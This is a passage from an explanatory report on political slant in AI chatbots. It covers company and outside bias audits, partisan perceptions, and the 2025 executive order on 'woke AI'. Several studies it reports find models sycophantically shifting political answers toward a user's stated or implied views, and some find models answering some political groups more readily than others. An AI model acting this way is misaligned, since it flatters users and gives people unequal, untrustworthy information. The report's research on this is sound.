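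Anthropic's test, which appeared a month later, uses pairs of prompts. A pair might consist of a request to argue that the Democrats have the better health policy and the same request for the Republicans. A Claude model then judges whether the two answers are equally detailed, well supported and willing. On 1,350 such pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97% of the time, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's own model didn't score highest, which counts somewhat in the test's favor.

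Paired prompts test whether a chatbot will help both sides equally, but they reveal little about how it answers by default. A chatbot could write two equally good speeches on request and still argue only for abolition when asked about the death penalty. The larger problem with both tests is that the company chooses the prompts, the standard and the grader, and then trains its next model knowing the results. An AI grader may also be politically slanted, as the judges in the role-play study were.

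### Two outside tests in 2026

In June 2026, the Washington Post tested chatbots' default answers to political questions. Its reporters sent the questions through the API, the developer interface that lets software use a model without the chatbot app, with no personalization and a 30-word limit. The Post then sorted each answer by whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), from the University of Michigan, highlighted the contrast between ChatGPT, which most often gave left-leaning arguments, and Gemini, which gave both perspectives.

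According to The Decoder, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments and just one contained only right-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. When the models were asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favor, that expansion could strengthen the economy. Some readers will consider that answer balanced, and others will think it makes a case for wars of conquest. The Decoder objects to the left-right sorting because the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights.

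A thirty-word limit leaves very little room to present two sides, so it may have made some models look more one-sided than they are in longer answers. But Gemini presented both sides under the same limit, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, tested models' preferences among candidates instead of policies. According to TechCrunch's account, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), the researchers asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. They told the models to give one name and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, and the two models agreed on fewer than one race in ten.

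These percentages show the direction of a preference much better than its strength. A model that rated the Democrat only slightly higher in every race, by 51 to 49, would pick the Democrat 100% of the time if it had to name one candidate and always named the one it rated higher. A model that rated every Republican unfit for office would produce the same percentage.

Web search results may also affect the slant a test measures. Blanco (2026) notes in *GPT elige demócratas, Grok elige republicanos* that the researchers had switched on web search. According to Bot Mutiny, Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and pages from X in 41%. These sources might help explain why Grok 4.3 leaned left on the Post's policy questions in June while Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in October, though xAI may also have changed the model between the two versions.

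OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. This is a fair objection to the 97% figure, because the app adds its own system prompt and few users forbid it to hedge. The objection applies equally to the Post's test and to most academic tests, which also use the API. But it doesn't remove the worry about candidates. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the day before the election that chatbots were recommending candidates to the voters who consulted them.

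Side by side, the independent results make it hard to name a most biased company.

| Company | Users' ratings, 2025 | Only left-leaning arguments, June 2026 | Forced choice of candidate, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Most left-leaning | 80% | Democrat, 97% |
| xAI | Second most left-leaning | 40% | Republican, 92% |
| DeepSeek | Near neutral | 70% | Not tested |
| Google | Near neutral | 7% | Not tested |

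The columns cover different versions of each company's models, so some of the differences between them may reflect real changes in the models. OpenAI and Google keep their places across the columns, but DeepSeek and xAI do not. Some respectable tests support calling xAI's Grok left-wing, and others support calling it right-wing.

### Models that answer to whoever seems to be asking

Almost all of these tests assume that a model has one political position that the right question will reveal. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that part of the result was sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards the user's apparent view. A multiple-choice question about immigration looks like something a researcher would send, so a model may answer as it would to an academic.

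One study used a factorial design to test whether models' answers change with how the asker introduces themselves. It put every question to six models, once with no introduction and once after each of five short introductions, so that nothing else differed. One introduction read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat". The questions were the 500 from Pew with the largest party gaps, plus the Political Compass and Pew's typology quiz. Including the first round of questionnaires, the study collected 30,990 answers.

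| Who is asking | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody identified | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the above |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction moved every model to the Republican side of the midpoint on Pew's questions. On the Political Compass, GPT-5 went from −1.07 to +0.47 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.26 to +0.73. Only GPT-4o stayed on the left of the Compass, at −0.50.

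The conservative introduction moved the models much further than the progressive one did. Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far a model's answers would have to shift to match those of each party's supporters, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the conservative introduction moved the models 0.081 to the right and the progressive one moved them 0.010 to the left, a ratio of about eight. The gap is smaller in percentage points, at 28 to 62 for the conservative introduction and 10 to 17 for the progressive one. A model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further left.

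To find out how models interpret questions from an unidentified asker, Törnberg and Schimmel asked them which answer the asker wanted to hear. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the asker was unidentified, 87% when the asker was identified as a progressive, and 19% when identified as a conservative. In a separate test, the models described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time.

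This is strong evidence that the asker's stated politics change the answers. It is much less certain that the models' usual left lean is itself a response to an imagined professor. A model might lean left for other reasons and still predict that people want to hear the answer it treats as correct. Törnberg and Schimmel also argue that accommodation explains why the models furthest to the left moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80), but that would happen under almost any explanation. If the conservative introduction works as an instruction to write like a Republican, for example, all six models would end up at roughly the same position, and those that started further from it would move further.

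Their own follow-up test counts against the idea that the models lean left mainly because they imagine a professor is asking. They told the models that the asker was an ordinary American answering a survey, a retiree answering a mail survey, or a student doing civics homework. If the idea were right, describing the asker as a retiree should have removed most of the lean. Instead, the retiree and ordinary American descriptions moved the answers about 0.03 to the right, and the student description barely moved them at all. Describing the asker as a conservative Republican moved the answers to the same 30 questions by 0.47.

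The political lean probably appears for most people who don't mention their politics, but it can disappear for someone who does. A single score for Claude or GPT-5 describes the model's answers to multiple-choice questions from an unidentified user. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that auditors vary who appears to be asking and publish both the model's starting position and how far it shifts.

### One set of answers, several verdicts

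A model's measured slant can depend on the scoring method even when its answers stay the same. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no policy questions, including one on the death penalty, and takes the liberal side on five and the conservative side on five. One researcher scores it against members of Congress, and another scores it against voters.

| | Liberal answers out of ten, Congress | Liberal answers out of ten, voters |
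| --- | --- | --- |
| Average Democrat (strong Democrat among voters) | 9 | 6 |
| Average Republican (strong Republican among voters) | 1 | 2 |
| Halfway point | 5 | 4 |
| The model | 5 | 5 |

The first researcher, who compares the model with members of Congress, finds it exactly halfway between the parties and calls it neutral. The second, who compares it with voters, finds it halfway between the voters' midpoint and the strong Democrats and calls it left-leaning. Neither has made a mistake, because the two groups have different midpoints. Members of Congress mostly vote with their party, while voters mix liberal and conservative positions. In this example, many Democratic voters side with conservatives on a few questions, as many do on the death penalty, which moves the voters' midpoint to the right.

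A third researcher, using the Post's method, might find that none of the ten answers gives both sides and classify them all as one-sided. A fourth might ask members of the public to rate the full text. If the five liberal answers were warm and the five conservative ones grudging, raters would probably see a left slant, which could not be detected by counting positions.

Only a fairly modest finding holds across methods. When users give no hint of their politics, most major chatbots favor the left more often than the right on contested American questions, and Democrats notice this too. The methods give no common figure for how far the chatbots lean, and there are exceptions, such as Gemini's balance in the Post's test or Grok's choice of candidates.

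### Why slant is not the same as error

The Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty contained no obvious factual errors, but it leaned left because it omitted the opposing view. An answer can also be wrong without being slanted, for instance if it gives every voter in a state the wrong registration deadline.

The two are harder to separate when the parties disagree about the facts. In the Pew survey, Republicans and Democrats differed widely on whether Black and White people are equally likely to receive the death penalty for similar crimes. Any clear answer, even a correct one, will look slanted to many people. If a company trained its model only to score well with raters, the easiest way to do that would be to make the answer vague.

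Hall accepts this limit. He told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be correct, and that some matters of fact or principle should outweigh perceptions of slant. The limit probably doesn't undermine the main result of the ratings study, because its 30 topics were mostly conflicts of values that facts can't resolve. Hall and his coauthors plan to test questions with clear factual answers next. He suspects that people might find a tone of just stating the facts biased.

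Some election researchers measure accuracy separately. For each state it covered, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) asked six companies' models 15 ordinary questions about when, where and how to vote, and gave them five prompts built around disputed claims. It assessed accuracy, sources and the handling of false claims separately. Questions about voting procedures suit this approach because election officials publish the right answers.

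A score that combines slant with other faults is difficult to use. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. About 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of all the answers failed without one. Grok made the most errors, in nearly 52% of its answers, and mainly tilted right, while the biased answers from the other three tilted left. A developer would need to know which fault to fix, because better fact-checking won't balance a one-sided answer.

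A slanted answer may not change anyone's mind. Aldahoul and colleagues ran an experiment in which voters discussed a policy issue with a model. On average, voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, but nearly all of that shift came from conversations in which the researchers had instructed the model to argue for one side. Without that instruction, the researchers detected no persuasive effect from the same models, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect they had said beforehand would matter.

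## How political identity affects users' judgements and the answers they receive

In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, Republicans and Democrats rated the same answers, but Republicans saw a stronger left slant, so the difference must come from the readers. In ordinary use, the answers can also differ, because an assistant may adjust them to what it has learned about the user.

### Why balanced text can look biased to both sides

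One source of such differences is the hostile media effect, in which people with strong opinions on opposite sides of an issue see the same coverage as biased against their own side. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper described it in 1985, after they showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television reports about a massacre in Beirut and each group thought the reports favored the other.

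A supporter of the death penalty could see a balanced answer as favoring abolition. If she thinks the arguments for abolition are poor, a whole paragraph of them seems generous, and an abolitionist may feel the same about the paragraph defending the death penalty. This reaction is sometimes reasonable, because when one side has much better evidence, equal space does favor the other.

Political identity usually has a small to moderate effect on people's judgements of a text, and the effect depends partly on who they think wrote it. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (Huh, Kubin and von Sikorski) describes an earlier experiment with an article about genetically modified food. Partisans saw a strong bias against their side when they thought a journalist had written it, but not when they thought a student had.

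Huh and colleagues ran a similar test with AI. They gave 1,197 Americans a balanced article about gun regulation, supposedly from USA Today, and varied only whether it was credited to a journalist, an AI, or both together. Readers saw less bias against their side when they thought an AI had written the article alone. People who already liked AI showed no such reduction, although the researchers had expected it to be largest among them.

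A common explanation is the "machine heuristic", the assumption that a machine has no opinions and therefore can't take sides. This assumption isn't the same as trust, since in the experiment reported in *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), people saw AI journalists as less biased than human ones but trusted the humans more.

### When a chatbot has a political reputation

This advantage seems to weaken once people associate a chatbot with a party. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans. When the researchers disclosed which model had written a check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's checks but not to Perplexity's. Among people who asked for fact-checks on X, Grok's users were also much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while Perplexity's users were much more likely to be Democrats.

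An accusation of bias can have a similar effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it over three rounds, some saw a blank screen and others read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the opposing party. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of Sam Altman with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever the reader was likely to oppose.

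Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points after the strongest warning, a 28% smaller effect. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. Democrats and Republicans reacted about equally, so the effect isn't limited to people who have heard for years that AI is "woke".

DiGiuseppe and Robison also examined the transcripts and found that people who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, rather than disengaging. This resembles how someone looks for the flaw in a decent argument from a political opponent.

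Still, nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained, and other evidence suggests that a chatbot's politics can matter even less. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots from the same OpenAI model. One drew on outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, the other on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart, and each was instructed to adopt an ideology that matched its sources. In the main experiment, 412 people used both chatbots and rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5.

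Users' trust in a headline rose by 0.93 points on average when a chatbot correctly called it true, and fell by 0.78 when a chatbot correctly called it false. The chatbot's political distance from the user made a clear difference only for true headlines that were awkward for the user's side. Users also believed the chatbots' mistakes, and their trust in a true headline fell by 0.96 points when a chatbot wrongly called it false.

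These experiments are compatible. He and colleagues gave people a list of news outlets and let them draw their own conclusions, while DiGiuseppe and Robison told people outright that the chatbot favored their opponents. A headline is also easier to check than a belief about tax cuts. People seem to accept corrections from a chatbot whose politics they oppose, but less readily after someone has told them to be suspicious of it. A politician who calls AI biased could therefore reduce its influence on their supporters even when its answers are accurate.

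### Party cues and their limits

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders about where the party stands on an issue. People who lack the time or interest to study the issue may adopt a position because their party's leaders hold it.

This is hard to test because Republicans usually agree with Republican leaders anyway. Trump's 2016 campaign made a test possible because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues. BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?* describes one question asked by the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope. They told some people that Trump supported raising the minimum wage above $10 an hour, then asked for their own view. They told others about a conservative statement he had made, or told them nothing about him.

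In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope reported that strong Republicans and people who approved of Trump were among the most likely to follow him, whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. So were people who knew little about politics and, more surprisingly, people who called themselves conservatives. For some of them, "conservative" apparently described a loyalty more than a set of issue positions.

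However, arguments can still persuade people when their party's leader disagrees. A larger experiment, *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, covered 24 issues and paired arguments with contrary statements by Trump or Joe Biden. The leaders' statements often moved their supporters more than the arguments did, but the arguments were just as persuasive with a contrary statement as without one. *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cuetaking?* reports that how far people follow their leader on an issue depends partly on the issue's importance.

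The evidence that people take cues from party leaders is weaker on AI, because most of it comes from ordinary surveys. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany were more likely than other parties' supporters to favor moderation of AI output, which matches what those parties' leaders say. But people also choose parties whose leaders already agree with them, so the match doesn't show who influenced whom.

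Republican voters have also disagreed with their leaders on AI. In the summer of 2025, the White House published a plan that opposed regulating AI programs. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless found that majorities of both parties backed five regulatory proposals then before Congress. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports a similar split between Trump's voters and his administration. Perhaps many voters hadn't heard the White House's position, or perhaps they care too much about harm to children to simply follow their leaders.

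### Why the parties' views of AI companies diverged

The change in what people think of the companies is a better candidate for a cue effect. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual survey of the reputations of well-known American firms, OpenAI's 2024 score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, according to Axios. By 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. The average party gap among the ten best-rated companies of 2026 was 2.3 points (Axios, 2026).

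The timing is consistent with people taking cues from their party. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and embraced the AI industry, and Republicans grew more favorable toward it while Democrats grew less so. But several other things happened in those two years that could also explain the shift.

Fear for jobs is one alternative explanation. In the same poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. The difference is modest, and dislike of the companies could cause this fear as easily as result from it. Age is another possible explanation, since younger people lean Democratic and worry more about entry-level work. But young people also leaned Democratic in 2024, when Democrats and Republicans rated OpenAI almost identically, so age can explain the change only if young people's own views of the company got worse.

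Democrats may also have reacted to what the companies did. The Washington Times (2026) mentions OpenAI's move from a nonprofit towards a for-profit business, and DiGiuseppe and Robison mention political donations by AI companies and executives, which helped inspire the left-wing "QuitGPT" campaign. A Democrat who cancels a subscription because of a donation to Trump's side is reacting to politics, but hardly following a cue from a Democratic leader.

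Anthropic's gap was only 1 point. Fear of unemployment ought to count against every AI company, so it can't easily explain why Democrats marked down OpenAI and not Anthropic. Cues explain the difference a little better. Early in 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to remove safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Republicans would then have had one cue in favor of AI companies in general and another against Anthropic, and the two might roughly cancel out.

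The data can't confirm that account. The poll first included Anthropic in 2026, so nobody knows how large Anthropic's partisan gap was before the quarrel. Many people may have known little about the company. Caltech has found significant party differences in whether Americans have heard of particular AI companies, so the Republicans and Democrats who rated Anthropic may not be typical of their parties. Cues probably contributed to the split over OpenAI, but showing this would take an experiment in which researchers told a random half of the respondents about Trump's position before they rated the company.

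### How each party misjudges the other's values

People also bring beliefs about their opponents to disputes over AI. *The Left and Right Think They Live on Different Planets* (Starts With Us, 2023) reports a May 2023 NORC survey of 1,003 adults about six general values, including personal responsibility, fair application of the law, and respect and compassion across differences. About nine in ten Democrats and nine in ten Republicans called each value very or extremely important, but only about a third in each party thought members of the other party would say the same. Independents misjudged both parties to a similar degree.

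Starts With Us campaigns against political hostility, so it had a reason to look for common ground, and these values are easy to endorse. Like the Pope's sentence about reverence for life, they are too vague to settle hard cases. That makes the misperception more striking, because most people thought their opponents would reject even such bland values.

The survey didn't cover AI, but its results suggest one reason why it might be hard to win support for a compromise. Suppose a company announces that conservatives and progressives have jointly written its chatbot's rule on fairness. A progressive who believes that conservatives don't care about fairness will wonder what her side gave up, and a conservative who believes the same about progressives will wonder the same thing.

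### An audit that varied the user

The findings so far concern how different readers judge the same text, but a chatbot can also give them different text. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, models shifted their quiz answers when someone said which party they supported, though few people open a conversation that way.

Timoneda imitated ordinary use more closely. His scripted users greet the assistant, explain why a subject is on their mind, and reveal their opinion over several messages without naming a party. They then ask a direct question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and press twice for an answer. The users differ only in their opinion, which he assigned at random. On abortion, the opinions ranged in five steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and in another set of conversations the user revealed no opinion.

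The experiment covered six systems: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Google's Gemma 4. Its five topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and whether pineapple belongs on pizza. There were 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and type of user, or 7,500 in total.

Timoneda tries to measure what he calls a "speech regime", a rule whose inputs are the user's apparent politics and the topic. The rule determines whether the assistant takes a position, which position it takes, and what it conveys in other ways, such as through the wording of a refusal or a later answer to a related question. If the rule gives the same result for every user, the assistant resembles a newspaper.

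He sorts the possible rules into five types. A fixed-position assistant answers most people and gives them the same answer. An engager also answers most people, but shifts its position towards each user's. An abstainer rarely takes a position. A conditional engager also usually declines, but adjusts its position to the user when it takes one. A selective abstainer answers some political groups much more often than others.

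These types can all have the same average score. On a scale where 0 means abortion should always be illegal and 10 means it should always be legal, an assistant that gives everyone a 5 averages 5. So does one that gives conservatives a 0 and liberals a 10. If the researcher scores refusals as 5, an assistant that never answers also averages 5. Timoneda therefore counted refusals separately.

### Abortion

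The six systems differed greatly on abortion.

| System | Answers without a position | Average position, lowest to highest across types of user | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 | Engager |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 | Conditional engager |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 | Conditional engager |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 | Conditional engager |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate | Selective abstainer |
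| Gemma 4 | 100% | None | Abstainer |

GPT-5.5 told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. In one sense this favored liberals, since only they received an answer that matched their own view. But the answer shifted slightly more for strong conservatives (about 2.0 points) than for strong liberals (about 1.6). It still didn't reach the conservatives' view because the answer given to a user who had revealed nothing averaged 6.8, which was already on the liberal side of the scale.

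Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else, so liberals were more likely to get a survey of both sides. It wasn't simply agreeing with the strong conservatives, because some of the positions it took with them were liberal and some were conservative. Perhaps their uncompromising case for an abortion ban drew Claude into arguing about exceptions, since its last reply before the question always raised cases such as rape or ectopic pregnancy with these users. Users couldn't have known about this difference from their own conversations.

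Timoneda counts a balanced answer without a verdict as a refusal, so a high refusal rate isn't necessarily a failing. Gemma's long explanations of both sides are close to what many people would call neutral. Timoneda objects to a policy that gives balanced answers to some users and opinions to others.

An assistant could also decline to answer the final question after taking a side in its earlier replies. DeepSeek refused most direct questions about abortion, but its last reply to the user's opinions averaged 2.9 with strong conservatives and 6.9 with strong liberals. Mistral did much the same. Grok pushed back against strong liberals and told them that abortion needed restrictions. This part of the analysis is more tentative than the rest because Timoneda hadn't planned it in advance.

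The shifts in position are also uncertain for systems that seldom answered. Claude's shifts are based on 65 answers and Grok's on 122. Under the worst assumptions about how the systems would have answered the questions they refused, only GPT-5.5's shift on abortion is sure to remain. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, graded all the answers, including their own. The main results hold when either model's grades are used alone, and the models' grades agreed reasonably well with a human coder's on a sample of 700 (a correlation of 0.74).

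After the abortion questions, the users asked whether people should have free access to guns, which they hadn't mentioned before. Only Grok's answers varied with the user's position on abortion. Grok had apparently inferred a general ideology and applied it to a new issue, so a user who opposes abortion but wants strict gun control could get an answer tailored to someone who opposes both.

### Climate change, pizza and Nazism

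On climate change, a score of 10 meant agreement with the scientific consensus that warming is serious and that people cause it. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged at least 9.8 with both strong skeptics and strong believers. Gemma also stated the consensus when it took a position, but it took none in nearly half of its answers to skeptics.

Grok averaged 6.8 with strong skeptics. Most of its answers to skeptics accepted that people cause climate change but played down the danger, and between a fifth and a third sided with the skeptic outright. Timoneda interprets this as accommodation, which is probably right but can't be the whole explanation. Grok averaged only 8.4 with users who strongly accepted the science, compared with 9.6 in its first answers to users who had revealed nothing. Talking about climate politics at all seems to have moved its answers away from the consensus.

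Every system condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it, and every system shifted towards the user's taste in pizza. The pizza result suggests that the systems that hold back on abortion can follow a user's opinion, but have learned or been instructed to do so less on political subjects.

### From Grok 3 to Grok 4.3

Timoneda ran the same abortion conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before he tested Grok 4.3. Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user pressed a second time. It then answered liberals most often, and its answers leaned towards the user's own politics, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. It gave strong conservatives only two answers, both scored 0.

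Grok 4.3's answers to conservatives still agreed with them, averaging 3.6 for moderate conservatives and 0.8 for strong ones, and it answered them more often than Grok 3 had. But its answers to strong liberals now scored between 3.9 and 4.7. With refusals scored as 5, the overall average fell only from 5.1 to 4.7, so an ordinary bias score would not have shown most of the change.

The direction matches Musk's complaints about left-wing AI. Timoneda adds that the data can't show whether xAI intended it or whether it was a side effect of other training. Outsiders also can't repeat the test, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

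### Labels, opinions and memory

Törnberg and Schimmel gave models a party label, while Timoneda's users only stated opinions, and these turn out to be different triggers. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated them by asking 13 models to comment on 450 short news items about policy questions. One item described stricter air-quality rules that had brought new renewable-energy projects and higher costs for manufacturers. The models saw the news with a description of the user's political type, an opinion from the user, both, or neither.

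A model that adjusts its answers to a user's political label has to guess the user's views from that label, which is a form of stereotyping, whereas a stated opinion requires no guess. Fu and colleagues found that a model's sensitivity to labels didn't predict its sensitivity to opinions, and that a label and an opinion together usually changed a model's answers less than the sum of their separate effects. A company that tested its assistant only with users who say they are Republicans or Democrats could therefore miss how it treats people who just talk about their views.

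The researchers also gave five of the models a political persona in the system prompt. This changed a model's starting political position but had little effect on how far the user could shift its answers. An operator who tells an assistant to be a centrist may get centrist default answers but nearly as much sycophancy as before.

Commercial assistants can carry what they learn from one conversation into the next. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up ChatGPT accounts with opposing views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programs, then asked each account eight questions about other subjects. The account with Republican views got more answers mentioning "economy" and "local", while the account with Democratic views got more mentioning "democracy" and "global". The test was very small and used an older model. Getting ChatGPT to save the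 views also took some effort, as it saved nothing about abortion from the Democratic account until the eighth message.

### What 160 ChatGPT users saw before the midterms

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports a test using real people's accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the center recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions through each person's account, twice with personalization on and twice with it off. Some questions asked where the candidates stood, and others asked for advice, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living matters most.

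The researchers asked each question twice because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the question is the same. This let them compare the effect of memory with ordinary variation. Two AI judges from different companies then scored the slant of each answer from −3 (towards the Democrats) to +3 (towards the Republicans), with no indication of which were personalized.

With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The center's figures imply that a standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread, is a little over 0.8 points here, so the shift is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Hardly anyone would notice that in a single answer. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the shift would move an answer from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

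The judges also found that ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. This supports OpenAI's objection to the October test that forced models to name a candidate. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized, and the researchers found no substantial difference in the answers' sources or tone.

These results are preliminary, and the center warns that the numbers may change. An average over 160 people could also hide larger shifts for those who often talk to ChatGPT about politics. Even with memory off, a model can often still have access to the user's name and approximate location, so the comparison may understate the effect of personalization.

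The shift is far smaller than the one Timoneda measured for GPT-5.5, whose answers differed by 3.6 points out of 10 between strong liberals and strong conservatives. Timoneda compared the two extremes, and his users had just spent several messages explaining their views on the issue they then asked about. The Princeton users were ordinary people whose earlier chats may have been mostly unrelated to politics. ChatGPT seems to shift its answers slightly towards a user's views when it has only limited information from earlier chats, while its underlying model shifts them much more when the user has just made a political argument.

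### Should an assistant adapt its values to the user?

If no single answer on abortion can satisfy both sides, a company could give people answers that start from their own values. A Catholic wife who asks about her marriage could get advice that takes her vow seriously, and her secular neighbor could get advice that doesn't mention it. The appeal is that neither would have to accept the other's assumptions, and the company wouldn't have to rank them.

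A second argument is about trust. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that people resist a chatbot they believe favors their opponents, so a conservative assistant might be better at correcting a conservative's mistakes. The fact-checking experiment supports this only modestly, because a chatbot from the user's own side was no better at reducing trust in false headlines and only slightly better at increasing trust in true ones.

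The main objection is that citizens would hear different things. In a second experiment, He and colleagues let 293 people choose between the two fact-checkers, and most liberals and conservatives chose the one that matched their politics. The left-wing one attracted 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates. The right-wing one attracted 64% of conservatives, and the remaining conservatives, more than a third, chose the left-wing one.

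The right-wing chatbot judged 80–86% of true headlines correctly, compared with 88–91% for the left-wing one, so people who picked the right-wing one were somewhat more likely to be misled. Real products disagree more. On posts that both Grok and Perplexity checked for users of X, one called the claim true and the other called it false about 14% of the time. People who trusted different chatbots would disagree about the facts in those posts, apart from any disagreement about values.

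A politically slanted assistant may also shift users' views towards its own. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reported this effect among both Democrats and Republicans. Aldahoul and colleagues found almost no such effect unless the model was instructed to persuade, so the danger is probably greater with chatbots built for advocacy than with ones that only have a political slant.

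*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on the kind of challenge that a perfectly agreeable assistant might leave out. The researchers had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one of the parties. The chatbot claimed to support either the participant's own party or the other one, and it either agreed or disagreed with the participant. When it shared the participant's party and agreed, it acted as a fully personalized assistant would.

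The researchers measured affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Compared with people who talked to an agreeable ally, those who talked to an agreeable opponent became less polarized by 5.3 points (11% of the starting average), and those who talked to a disagreeing ally by 3.1 points (about 7%). The agreeable opponent mainly made people warmer towards the other party, while the disagreeing ally mainly made them cooler towards their own, which not everyone would consider an improvement.

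People's positions on the issue didn't change, but they came to see the parties as closer together on it, which is relevant to the misperceptions in the NORC survey. When Kim and colleagues surveyed them again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared. People also found the conversations that broke their expectations less satisfying, so a company that lets users choose, or trains on their ratings, will tend to give them an ally that agrees with them.

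Kim and colleagues compared the other conversations with the agreeable one, so their results show that the agreeable one did less good, not that personalization makes people more hostile. Most people also encounter disagreement elsewhere, such as from relatives.

Whether it is acceptable to tailor answers to a user's views depends largely on whether the user asked for it. Someone who sets an assistant to answer from a Catholic point of view knows what she is getting, can change the setting, and can ask what a secular adviser would say. None of Timoneda's scripted users asked for answers that suited their politics. The argument from free choice supports letting users choose a viewpoint, but not having the assistant guess which one they want.

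A reasonable compromise would be to let users choose the values an answer starts from while keeping the facts the same for everyone. Four of the six systems already did this with climate change. It would be harder with the death penalty, because the parties also disagree about the facts, and a user might well see the shared facts as the other side's. An assistant could also say when it has drawn on a user's politics and offer to answer again without them. ChatGPT users can already turn its memory off, but they would have to compare many pairs of answers to detect a slant as faint as the one in the Princeton accounts.

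## Government pressure on AI values in the United States

So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves how their AI assistants answer by default. Since July 2025 the federal government has tried to influence those decisions, first as a customer and then also as a regulator.

### Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It covers the large language models that federal agencies buy.

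Section 1 gives the reasons, describing diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort a model's answers. It cites as evidence Gemini's historical pictures, an answer about misgendering and nuclear war, and a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made such images for people of other races.

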